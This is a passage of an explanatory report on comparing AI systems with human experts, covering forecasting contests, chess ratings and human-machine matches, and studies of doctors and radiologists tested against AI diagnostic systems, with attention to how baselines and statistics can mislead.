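The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its interval in the table is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935.

If the Pros gave 50% to something that happened, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 41%, a score of −1.25 means 49.4%, and a score of −0.26 means 49.9%. The Pros' lead was large in mid-2025 and had nearly disappeared by the following spring.

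The small change from spring to summer is little evidence of a real difference. The summer interval is wider, and Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the difference between the seasons. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise spring result, gives about −1.0 with an interval of roughly −4 to 2. The Pros may still have had a slight lead, but a lead as large as in 2025 is very unlikely.

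The series also makes one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July, Good Judgment quoted a Metaculus statement that Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but the spring 2026 results did not come out until September.

The Pros look better when everyone is scored individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. By summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. But the Pros could read one another's reasoning and the bots could not, so these weren't entirely individual performances. A Pro who missed an important news story might learn about it from a colleague's comment. The team scores are fairer because both sides benefit from combining several views.

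Adding more bots to the team lowered its score. In summer, the ten best bots had a head-to-head score of −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Someone who judged AI by the average entry would therefore conclude that the Pros were still well ahead. The best bots had a lot of software around the language model, for example to search for news and average repeated forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software of this kind is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

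### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on the same site. Preseen's bot finished third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points. Humans were second and third, with 621 and 588 points, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thought they were close.

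In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The cup is impressive evidence that a bot can compete with strong human forecasters, but weaker evidence about which side is better overall, because winning against a large field takes luck as well as skill, and the result depends on which people and bots enter. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches.

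### Where the two contests agree and disagree

ForecastBench and FutureEval have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. ForecastBench has many AI forecasts, but its human score is old and can be compared with current AI scores only through statistical estimates. FutureEval has current human scores on identical questions, but only about a hundred questions a season. If AI systems had caught up on ForecastBench only because its human baseline was frozen, the Pros should still have had a clear lead on FutureEval, and they didn't. As of December 2026, the best specialized AI systems forecast about as accurately as small groups of excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

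Neither contest provides much evidence about longer-range forecasts. FutureEval's questions all resolve within a few months. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but those dates haven't arrived, and only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved after two years.

The contests' results do differ on yes-or-no questions. Cassi's system is slightly ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, which are all yes-or-no. In FutureEval's spring season, the bot team was slightly behind on yes-or-no questions, at −2.5, and ahead on numerical ones, at 3.5. These differences are small enough to be luck. They could also arise because ForecastBench gives everyone a market price to start from, while FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

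Cassi also entered FutureEval in spring and did much worse there. On the individual leaderboard for the 99 shared questions, it finished 14th, behind all ten Pros. Its average score was 17.4, with an interval of 9.7 to 25.2, while the Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. This was an earlier version than the one that passed the superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the Pros could share their research. Even so, ForecastBench alone is not enough to conclude that Cassi's system forecasts better than a Metaculus Pro.

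## What does chess show about measuring a lead?

Forecasting contests can't yet settle whether AI systems are slightly better or slightly worse than top forecasters, partly because a season has only about a hundred shared questions. A lead is much easier to measure in chess. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody has to grade the play. Strong players play hundreds of official games, and their ratings change with the results. The advantage of playing white is also well understood. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analyzed 7.7 million games and found that it is worth about 19 rating points when the players average 1800, and 36 when they average 2400. Organizers can balance this by having players alternate colors.

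Chess ratings have exaggerated leads for years, and the most famous match between a human and a machine was too short to show which was stronger.

### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo devised the rating system. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970, according to Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. A rating means nothing by itself, but the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw:

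A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, 200 points to 0.76 and 400 points to 0.91.

After each game, the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

K controls how much one game changes a player's rating. FIDE (2023) sets it at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for most other players, and 10 for anyone who has reached a rating of 2400.

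Suppose Priya, rated 1800, plays Tomas, rated 2000, and both have a K of 20. Priya's expected score is 0.24. If Priya wins, she gains 20 × 0.76, or 15.2 points, and Tomas loses the same number. She gains 5.2 points for a draw and loses 4.8 for a loss. If the ratings are right, these gains and losses cancel out over many games. If Priya has improved, her rating will rise until the predictions match the results again.

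A small K limits the effect of a lucky day, but it also makes ratings slow to reflect real changes in skill. Juniors tend to improve quickly, which is a good reason to use a larger K for them.

### First ratings regress

Players now get a first rating after as few as five games, so luck affects it a lot. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, reports in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024) that players who started between 1100 and 1199 in 2010–2013 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games. Those who started above 2000 lost points on average, even though many of them were probably young and improving.

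Since March 2024, FIDE has added two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's results. Without them, a newcomer's score of 4 out of 5 against players rated 2000 would suggest a rating of 2240, because FIDE's table converts a score of 80% to a lead of 240 points. With them, the score becomes 5 out of 7 against opponents who average 1943, and the first rating is 2101. Adding the draws is a simple form of the shrinkage that Efron and Morris applied to baseball players.

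### Favorites score less than their ratings predict

Errors remain after players have settled into the system. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared the formula with 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. The formula predicted that players with a 240-point lead would score 80%, but they scored about 76%, which is what it predicts for a 200-point lead. The same ratio held for leads of any size, with players scoring as the formula predicts for a lead about 83% as large.

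The problem later got worse. In the five years before the 2024 report, players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the 76% the formula predicts. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating. Results of games between masters were closer to the formula's predictions.

Random error in the ratings explains part of this. If a player is rated 200 points above an opponent, but the real lead is equally likely to be 0 or 400, the player's expected score is the average of 50% and 91%. That is about 70%, well below the 76% for a lead of exactly 200. Extra skill adds less to the score as a lead grows, so a real lead 200 points smaller than the rated one lowers the expected score more than a lead 200 points larger raises it. *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018) points out that every rating formula with this general shape has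 the same bias. Regression to the mean adds to this bias.

But luck probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. By a rough calculation, a player with constant skill and a K of 20 will typically have a rating within about 35 points of the right value. Errors that small would lower a 200-point favorite's score by about 1 percentage point, not 8.

Sonas blames most of the problem on newcomers whose first ratings were too low. They took points from established players, who then became underrated and took points from others. In an extreme example from a post on the chess site Lichess, an adult rated 1900 plays an equally strong opponent rated 1500. The formula gives the adult an expected score of 92%, so the adult loses 8.4 points if they draw. Playing more games doesn't fix this kind of error if underrated newcomers keep arriving.

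Course notes from the University at Buffalo independently support Sonas's view. They compare ratings with the share of moves that a chess engine (a chess-playing program) scores as good. The relationship bends sharply near 2000, and Sonas's proposed correction for lower ratings almost exactly straightens it. FIDE made the correction in March 2024, raising players rated 1000 by 400 points, to 1400, and others below 2000 by smaller amounts. According to Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, ratings were still deflating in the data up to June 2025.

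When an AI system is compared with people, a lead calculated from ratings is therefore weaker evidence than a lead measured in games between them. In this case, the ratings would have overstated a 200-point favorite's lead by about 70 points compared with its actual results.

### A record tournament

The 2014 Sinquefield Cup shows what happens after an extreme success. Six of the world's top ten players, with an average rating of 2802, played each other twice. Fabiano Caruana won his first seven games and drew the last three, scoring 8.5 out of 10, according to US Chess Champs' *2014 Sinquefield Cup* and FIDE's report.

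A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score would match their actual score. Klein reports in *"The Streak" Ends, but Caruana Draws Carlsen to Clinch* that Caruana's was 3592 after the seven wins and that a single draw lowered it to 3273. The first figure was mostly an artifact of FIDE's table, which counts a perfect score as an 800-point lead because no finite lead gives an expected score of 100%. Over all ten games, the table gives Caruana a performance rating of about 3098.

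The update rule changed Caruana's rating much less. Caruana had an expected score of about 5 and a K of 10, so scoring 3.5 points more than expected raised the rating from 2801 to about 2836. The official rating reached 2844 in October 2014, which ChessBase describes as Caruana's highest ever. In December 2026 it was 2792, almost the same as before the tournament, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Caruana was still one of the three best players in the world.

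If half the games in such a tournament are draws, a player exactly as strong as the others will score 8.5 or more about once in 800 attempts. Caruana may well have been playing better than usual that month. But people remember this tournament because it was a record, and anyone who used it as the human baseline would have set that baseline about 300 points too high.

### How long does the lead last?

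The best players often keep their leads for a long time. Magnus Carlsen completed 15 unbroken years as world number one in July 2026, according to *Magnus Carlsen completes 15 unbroken years as world No 1* (Price, 2026). He has since lost almost 20 points at an event in Budapest, and in December his rating was 2804, only 12 points ahead of Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. That lead gives him an expected score of just under 52% against either of them.

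Nakamura's rating has varied more. It peaked in October 2015, later fell to 2736, and returned to its peak ten years after first reaching it, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). Someone who tested Nakamura at the low point might have mistaken a temporary slump for the effects of age.

Analysts can also measure skill by checking each move with an engine, which gives them dozens of observations per game instead of one result. ChessDS's *XPAR by Player and Year* (2026) uses such a measure to identify each year's top five among players with at least 15 games. Fifteen players first made the top five in the 1990s. Seven never made it again, and the other eight made it again at least eight years later. Viswanathan Anand was in the top five in 1991, at 21, and in 2014, at 44. None of the fifteen made it after 45, but a player who hasn't declined can still drop out of the top five if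 rivals improve.

The seven who appeared only once probably include some players who had a lucky year. Grading moves reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In November 2026, ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) put Caruana at 2833 based on 135 games, with an interval from 2807 to 2859. Denis Lazavik had a higher estimate, 2857, but it was based on only 64 games and had a wider interval, from 2811 to 2903. ChessDS ranks players by the lower end of the interval to keep those with few games from dominating the list, which put Lazavik only one place above Caruana.

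The standard of human play also changes. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, found that the best players improved markedly in the late 1990s, as personal computers and the internet became available, and again in the late 2010s, with neural-network engines. The effects differed by age and skill. A baseline from before either period would have underestimated later players.

### What six games can show

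In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5. The computer won two games, drew three and lost one. The size of its lead can be estimated as follows:

1. Deep Blue averaged 3.5/6, or 0.583 points per game.
2. Solving the Elo formula for the lead gives 400 × log10(score / (1 − score)). For a score of 0.583, that is about 58 points.
3. The six results have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.15.
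4. A 95% interval for the average score is therefore about 0.28 to 0.88.
5. The same formula converts these scores to a range from 160 points weaker than Kasparov to 350 points stronger.

This method is rough with only six games, but the match clearly left a very wide range of possible rating gaps. If the two had been equally strong and had drawn half their games, Deep Blue would still have won the match 39% of the time. With a similar share of draws, it would have won about 10% of the time even if Kasparov had been 100 points stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* likewise notes that the win doesn't imply Deep Blue had a higher rating.

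The next few matches didn't settle the question. Vladimir Kramnik drew with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in early 2003. In October 2003, Sonas thought the contest looked "dead-even" and doubted that computers would inevitably surpass humans.

The doubt did not last long. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, a top-ten player, by 5.5 to 0.5. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, a given player will score that well only about 3 times in 1,000. The following year Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, by 4 to 2.

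AI Impacts also dates the crossover to 2006, using a Swedish list on which the program Rybka was rated 2902, compared with Kasparov's best rating of 2851. But the programs on that list earned their ratings mainly by playing each other, so the two figures weren't directly comparable. The results against Adams and Kramnik are more convincing.

Today's engines are far stronger. The leading engine, Stockfish, had a rating of 3652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). This is 848 points above Carlsen's December rating, but the difference is not an exact measure of the lead, because these two ratings also come from separate groups of players.

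### A rating depends on the opponents

A Google DeepMind chess model from 2024 shows how much a rating can depend on the choice of opponents. Most engines calculate many moves ahead, but this one chose its moves without any search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) gives its rating in fast games on Lichess as 2895 against people but only about 2300 against bots. Between two players, a difference of 600 points normally gives the stronger one an expected score of 97%.

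The paper suggests three possible reasons: very different groups of opponents, minor technical problems, and bots that may exploit weaknesses that people don't. The higher figure is more relevant to a claim about playing people on Lichess, but it doesn't show how the model would do against an opponent that knows how to attack its weak points. The higher figure also isn't a FIDE rating, since Lichess has its own pool of players and its games are much faster.

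Later models without search are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one called BT4, which beat a human rated above 2100 in all five of their games. A player who wins 70% of games against that opponent has about a one-in-six chance of winning five in a row, so this result alone doesn't establish grandmaster strength.

A rating earned against a mix of people and bots is harder to interpret as a comparison with people. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a model earned a Lichess rating of 1493, plus or minus 61, from 55 fast games. The paper describes this as better than 51% of players on the site, but only 13% of the games were against people. Testing only against bots can produce too little variety. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that few weak bots were available,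 so the same pairings recurred and the games were often repetitive. Nearly identical games provide much less information about a model's strength than the same number of different games.

Even official ratings can depend on who plays whom. In September 2025 Nakamura, who needed games to qualify for another event, gained nine points by winning 11 games against players rated no higher than 2250. This was possible because FIDE treated any lead above 400 points as exactly 400, so every win earned a top player at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports that FIDE removed this limit for players above 2650 from October. The new rule may be too harsh. Players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% in 199 earlier games against opponents rated below 2000, but the formula now gives them an expected score close to 100%.

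### Which human should be the bar?

Human skill at chess varies widely. FIDE's published ratings start at 1400, and the best player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2804. Even grandmasters differ widely in skill. A player at 2500, the rating needed for the title, has an expected score of only 15% against Carlsen. The University at Buffalo notes list the world's 100th-best player at 2638, and Carlsen would still have an expected score of 72% against that player. Only 13 people had ever reached 2800 when the notes appeared.

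Machines took decades to cross this range. AI Impacts counts about 49 years from the first complete chess program in 1957, which played roughly like a beginner, to the first superhuman program in 2006. Beating a strong national player was an intermediate bar. In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy bet the Scottish champion David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years (Internet Chess Club, 2025). Levy won the bet in 1978 but lost 4–0 to the computer Deep Thought in 1989.

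Chess programs reached "human level" in the 1950s, the 1980s or the 2000s, depending on which players they are compared with. A typical player would have been a reasonable baseline for a program meant to give club members a good game. To claim that machines had surpassed human ability, developers needed a program that could beat the best players, not just an average grandmaster.

The time between these bars varies by task. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that machines took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman in Go, and about 20 years to go from beginner to a high professional level in the video game StarCraft. In a well-known image classification test, they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. These ranges have different endpoints, so their lengths aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that an AI system that has just passed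 typical experts could be anywhere from a few years to decades away from passing the best ones, so evaluators should report comparisons with both groups when they can.

### What most AI evaluations lack

Most expert baselines come from testing a small number of people once. Evaluators can calculate an average from that, but they can't tell whether the best person would stay ahead on a second set of tasks. Chess players get that second test at their next tournament, so statisticians don't have to arrange one. Metaculus's repeated contests between bots and professional forecasters are closer to this than ForecastBench's single human round, but they still provide far fewer results per person than a chess career does.

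Chess also has standard conditions. FIDE requires at least two hours of thinking time per player in a standard rated game when either player is rated 2400 or higher. Players care about their ratings, and they have usually practised the exact task for years. Someone paid to attempt an unfamiliar AI benchmark may be less motivated and have no practice, so a low score could be due to either the person's skill or the conditions.

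The clear result of a chess game is its hardest feature to copy in other evaluations. If the people who define the right answer disagree, as experts often do about a medical diagnosis, even thousands of scored answers may not reliably show who is ahead.

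## How consistent are doctors, and how fair are tests of AI against them?

Diagnoses are harder to score than chess games, but researchers have been giving doctors identical cases since the 1970s, and there is good evidence that doctors are less consistent than most people would expect. Their scores also depend on the test conditions.

### Good at one case, average at the next

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced physicians work through simulated cases to find out what makes some doctors better diagnosticians than others. The physicians whom colleagues had named as outstanding didn't clearly outperform the rest. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, physicians in the studies of that period formed a few hypotheses early and then gathered information to test them. Medical students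 did the same, but the experts had better hypotheses. These studies also found that success on one case didn't predict success on another.

Researchers call this case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning* describes it as the most reproducible result in the field, and adds that doctors are inconsistent even across cases with the same diagnosis. Many medical exam designers had hoped to find a general problem-solving skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* recounts that by 1985 one of them, Christine McGuire, was complaining about a "mind-numbing torrent of studies" that kept reporting the same findings. But in 2006, Norman, Bordage and colleagues found that scores on a Canadian licensing exam varied even more between questions about the same case than between cases.

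The number of cases needed for a dependable score depends on the correlation between a doctor's scores on two cases, which is typically about 0.1 to 0.3 in this research. If that correlation is r, the reliability of a doctor's average over n cases is:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between two cases | Reliability with 5 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 | Cases needed for 0.9 |
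|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 10 | 21 |

Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.8 before they make decisions about individual doctors. In the middle row, that takes 16 cases, or a full working day at half an hour per case. If an evaluator tests doctors on five cases and reports the best doctor's score, luck therefore has a large effect on that score.

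Averaging over many doctors reduces this kind of luck but doesn't make up for having few cases. If 200 doctors each attempt the same five cases, their average score will measure very precisely how doctors do on those five, but it could still be a poor guide to how they do on others, especially if two of the five involve the same rare disease.

### How much radiologists disagree

Mammograms are well suited to studying disagreement between doctors because many radiologists can read the same images and researchers can later check which women had cancer. Elmore, Wells and colleagues (1994) had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Twenty-seven of the women had cancer, and the other 123 had no sign of it three years later. Individual radiologists recommended an immediate workup for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and 11% to 65% of the women without it.

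Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996) used a much broader sample of 108 radiologists from 50 American mammography centers, who each read the same 79 mammograms. The share of cancers they detected (their sensitivity) varied by at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women they would have sent for a biopsy varied by at least 45. But the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on how cautious each radiologist was, varied by only about 11 points. It is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without.

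Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about how suspicious a mammogram has to look before a woman needs more tests. An AI system that finds fewer cancers than a radiologist but also raises fewer false alarms may be just as skilled but use a stricter threshold. Evaluators should compare the whole ROC curve or set the AI system's threshold to match the radiologists'.

Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. Howard, Wells and colleagues report in *Variability of Radiologists' Mammographic Interpretations and Recommendations for Management* that the project behind the 1994 study had the same ten radiologists read the 150 mammograms twice, five months apart. In a 2000 study, Wendie Berg and colleagues had five experienced radiologists reread a small set after two months. The radiologists repeated their original choice between further tests and routine follow-up in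 47 of 55 readings, or 85%.

Some of the spread in these studies may come from their design. In *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial published alongside the 1994 study, Kopans (1994) accepted that radiologists differ in skill but argued that the study's design had amplified their disagreement. Nearly one in five of the women in the study had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening.

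But radiologists also vary widely in everyday practice. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 mammograms ordered because of a possible sign of cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Luck must explain part of this range, because some radiologists will have seen very few cancers. A radiologist who detects 79% of cancers in the long run but sees only ten will find all ten about one time in ten, and six or fewer about one time in seven. A score of 27% is harder to explain by luck alone.

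### Does experience help?

Reports on AI evaluations often give the doctors' years of experience as a sign of their quality. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 sets of results on how performance relates to years in practice or age.

| Finding | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| More experienced doctors did worse on every outcome | 32 |
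| They did worse on some outcomes, with no link for others | 13 |
| Performance rose and then fell | 2 |
| No link | 13 |
| They did better on some outcomes, with no link for others | 1 |
| They did better on every outcome | 1 |

All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that doctors with more years of experience knew less. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors learn most of their methods in training and don't always update them.

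The table counts results but not their sizes, and some were small. In the strongest study of patient outcomes, which covered 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so even this estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. Studies that found no link may also have been less likely to be published.

The measure of quality is also open to question, because many of the studies checked whether doctors followed current guidelines, which favors people who trained recently. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors may have better judgment in complex cases, which nobody had tested rigorously. They also point out that the result could be a difference between generations, in which case doctors who trained after evidence-based medicine became standard may not fall behind in the same way.

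Radiology provides a counterexample. In a study of 24 radiologists and 8,734 screening mammograms, the younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives, according to *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*. Some of that difference may come from extra caution rather than less skill.

Overall, years in practice are a poor way to choose doctors for a baseline. A panel with a median of 12 years isn't necessarily stronger than one with a median of five, though long experience doesn't make a doctor a bad choice.

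### How the test changes the score

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' performance in a study with their performance at work. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with a set of others that all nine read. On average they had done better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and the differences between them had been smaller there (p < 0.01). So a laboratory study can make radiologists look less accurate and less consistent than they are with real patients. Nine people is a small sample, and the evidence for the first result isn't overwhelming, but the design is strong because it compares the same people reading the same images.

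Researchers usually build test sets with a higher share of disease than ordinary screening would find, as the mammography studies did, because at ordinary rates a study would need about 20,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers. But readers who expect many cancers may flag anything doubtful, which raises both their sensitivity and their false positives. An AI system with a fixed threshold doesn't react to the mix of cases. False alarms also have no consequences for readers in a laboratory study, because they don't have to tell a healthy patient that they need a biopsy.

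Many studies also ban the tools that doctors use every day. McDuff and colleagues (2025) measured how much search engines and standard medical resources help doctors diagnose difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top ten in about 36% of cases unaided and 44% with these tools. Google's language model alone did so in 59% of cases, so the tools closed only about a third of the gap between unaided doctors and the model.

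A doctor's usual tools are becoming harder to define. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* cites a 2026 survey in which 72% of American doctors said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. Comparing AI with unaided people requires banning AI use, but doctors who now rely on it may have lost some of their unaided skill. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) deals with this sensibly by getting both an unaided and an aided baseline from the same doctors. Its primary care physicians first wrote a plan with any standard non-AI references they liked, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could revise the plan. An automated grader scored both versions.

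### Britain's mammogram readers

The best-recruited human baseline in this field comes from *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, by Chen, Taib and colleagues (2023). They ran a commercial AI system from Lunit on two 60-case test sets from PERFORMS, which British mammogram readers take regularly to check the quality of their work on difficult cases. They compared the system with 552 people who had taken the same tests, including 315 radiologists and 206 specially trained radiographers.

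The readers had taken the tests as part of their jobs, which avoids the usual problem of comparing AI with people who volunteered for the study. They found 90% of the cancers and correctly cleared 76% of the breasts without cancer. The AI system found 84% and cleared 89% at the threshold its developer recommended. When Chen and colleagues matched its threshold to the average reader, it found 91% and cleared 77%, making it about as good as that reader.

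The test conditions were less realistic than the recruitment. These readers would have recalled about 24% of the healthy breasts, whereas the British screening program recalls about 4% of the women it screens. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the scores are not a reliable estimate of the readers' accuracy at work. The program also normally has two people read each mammogram and settles their disagreements, which gives it an advantage over a single reader.

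A better baseline would probably not change the finding that the system matched an average reader on hard test cases, because a more representative group of readers is hard to imagine. The test can't show whether the system would match the screening program, or whether readers would have performed better in their own clinics, as the radiologists in the laboratory effect study did, and so beaten the system.

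### Microsoft's 21 generalists

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, reported a much larger gap. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives one final diagnosis. A language model acts as the medical record and reveals only what they ask for. The most accurate version of Microsoft's system, in which a language model simulates a panel of five doctors, got 85.5% of the cases right, while the human doctors averaged 19.9%.

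The doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, although the cases had been hard enough to publish. They could order as many tests as they liked but couldn't use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer.

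References alone wouldn't rescue the doctors. Even if their accuracy had doubled, which is far more than search added in the study by McDuff and colleagues, they would have scored about 40%. The best of the 21 scored 41%, and GPT-4o, an older model working without the panel, scored 49.3%. (If all 21 had been equally skilled, luck alone would probably have put the best of them at about a third, so that doctor probably was better than the others.)

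The choice of generalists matters more. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist and isn't expected to name the exact type. Nori and colleagues therefore ask whether to compare AI with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The rarity of the diseases probably widens the gap. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested doctors from residents to senior specialists and found that their accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, while the AI system's stayed about the same.

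The study provides strong evidence that the system beats a lone generalist on rare and puzzling cases, and that finding would hold in a fairer test. It doesn't show that AI is four times as good as doctors at diagnosis, because it didn't test a team of the right specialists, who might have scored 50% or 80%. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

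### Two doctors in Boston

The best-known physician comparison of 2026 is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues. It tested OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, in six experiments. In the most realistic one, o1 and two doctors read the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages. The table shows how often the list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

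| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after the nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 was ahead of the better doctor by nine patients, then eight, then two. The two doctors differed from each other by four, seven and seven. The gap between the doctors was therefore nearly as large as o1's lead in the second comparison, and larger at admission. A third doctor might well have matched o1, or done worse than either colleague. Radiology researchers have statistical models that treat both the doctors and the patients as samples, but two doctors are too few to estimate much about doctors in general with any model.

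According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), both doctors were board-certified in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. That choice is defensible because all the patients were later admitted to general medicine or intensive care, but it makes headlines about beating emergency doctors misleading. The paper doesn't explain how the two were recruited. Both saw the same text as o1 and couldn't examine or question the patients. By the later stages, that text included the treating doctors' assessments, so the test partly measured the ability to use a colleague's conclusions.

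Two other internists, both of whom co-wrote the paper, decided each patient's final diagnosis from the full medical record and graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI system, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. But their initial scores agreed on only 54% of the lists, so the measurement was noisy even with good blinding.

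The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* mostly praised the study. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called its evaluation methods exemplary. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the task was to write second opinions, not to manage patients.

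*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tested a system called Doctorina, is much clearer about recruitment. Its researchers approached doctors directly and required a Polish medical licence, current work or training in a relevant specialty, and no involvement in developing the system. Five specialists and three second-year residents were paid to take part in a single six-hour session in Warsaw, watched by an independent observer. They had tried the software on a practice case the day before. Eight doctors who were free for a whole session are not a random sample of Polish physicians.

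### Where the hundreds of doctors were

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Raj Manrai, an author of the Boston study, as saying the model beat "our very large physician baseline". That baseline comes from the study's other experiments, which used written cases. In most of them, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with frozen baselines, the scores doctors had received in previous studies. The results varied widely.

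The largest gap was on five cases about managing a patient's care. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who could use the internet and standard medical references, so a lack of references can't explain the gap. After adjustment, the gap was 48 points, with an interval from 38 to 59.

Differences between graders might explain some of the gap. Two physicians scored o1-preview's answers for the new study using the old study's scoring guide, while the scores for the doctors and GPT-4 (42%) came from the old study. If the new graders were more generous, that would raise o1-preview's lead over both. Grading alone probably can't explain a difference of 48 points, so the model likely does lead, but by an uncertain amount. Having the same graders score the old and new answers together, without knowing which were which, would settle the matter. The comparison also uses only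 five cases, which is very few given how much performance varies from case to case.

On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors with references. The adjusted gap was 20 points, but its interval ran from just below zero to 41, so it would take more cases to tell whether the model outperforms the doctors.

The result of the third comparison depends on what counts as good reasoning. Graders scored responses to 20 teaching cases on a ten-point scale for how well a doctor documents their reasoning. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses and experienced doctors on 28 of 80. But the model and the doctors did not differ significantly in how many of the dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses they listed. Doctors often write short notes, so the gap in scores may reflect thoroughness on paper more than medical skill.

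The 2024 paper had "superhuman" in its title and reported superhuman abilities in all its experiments. The published 2026 version drops the word from the title and acknowledges that o1 didn't always improve clearly on earlier models.

### Doctors with time and references

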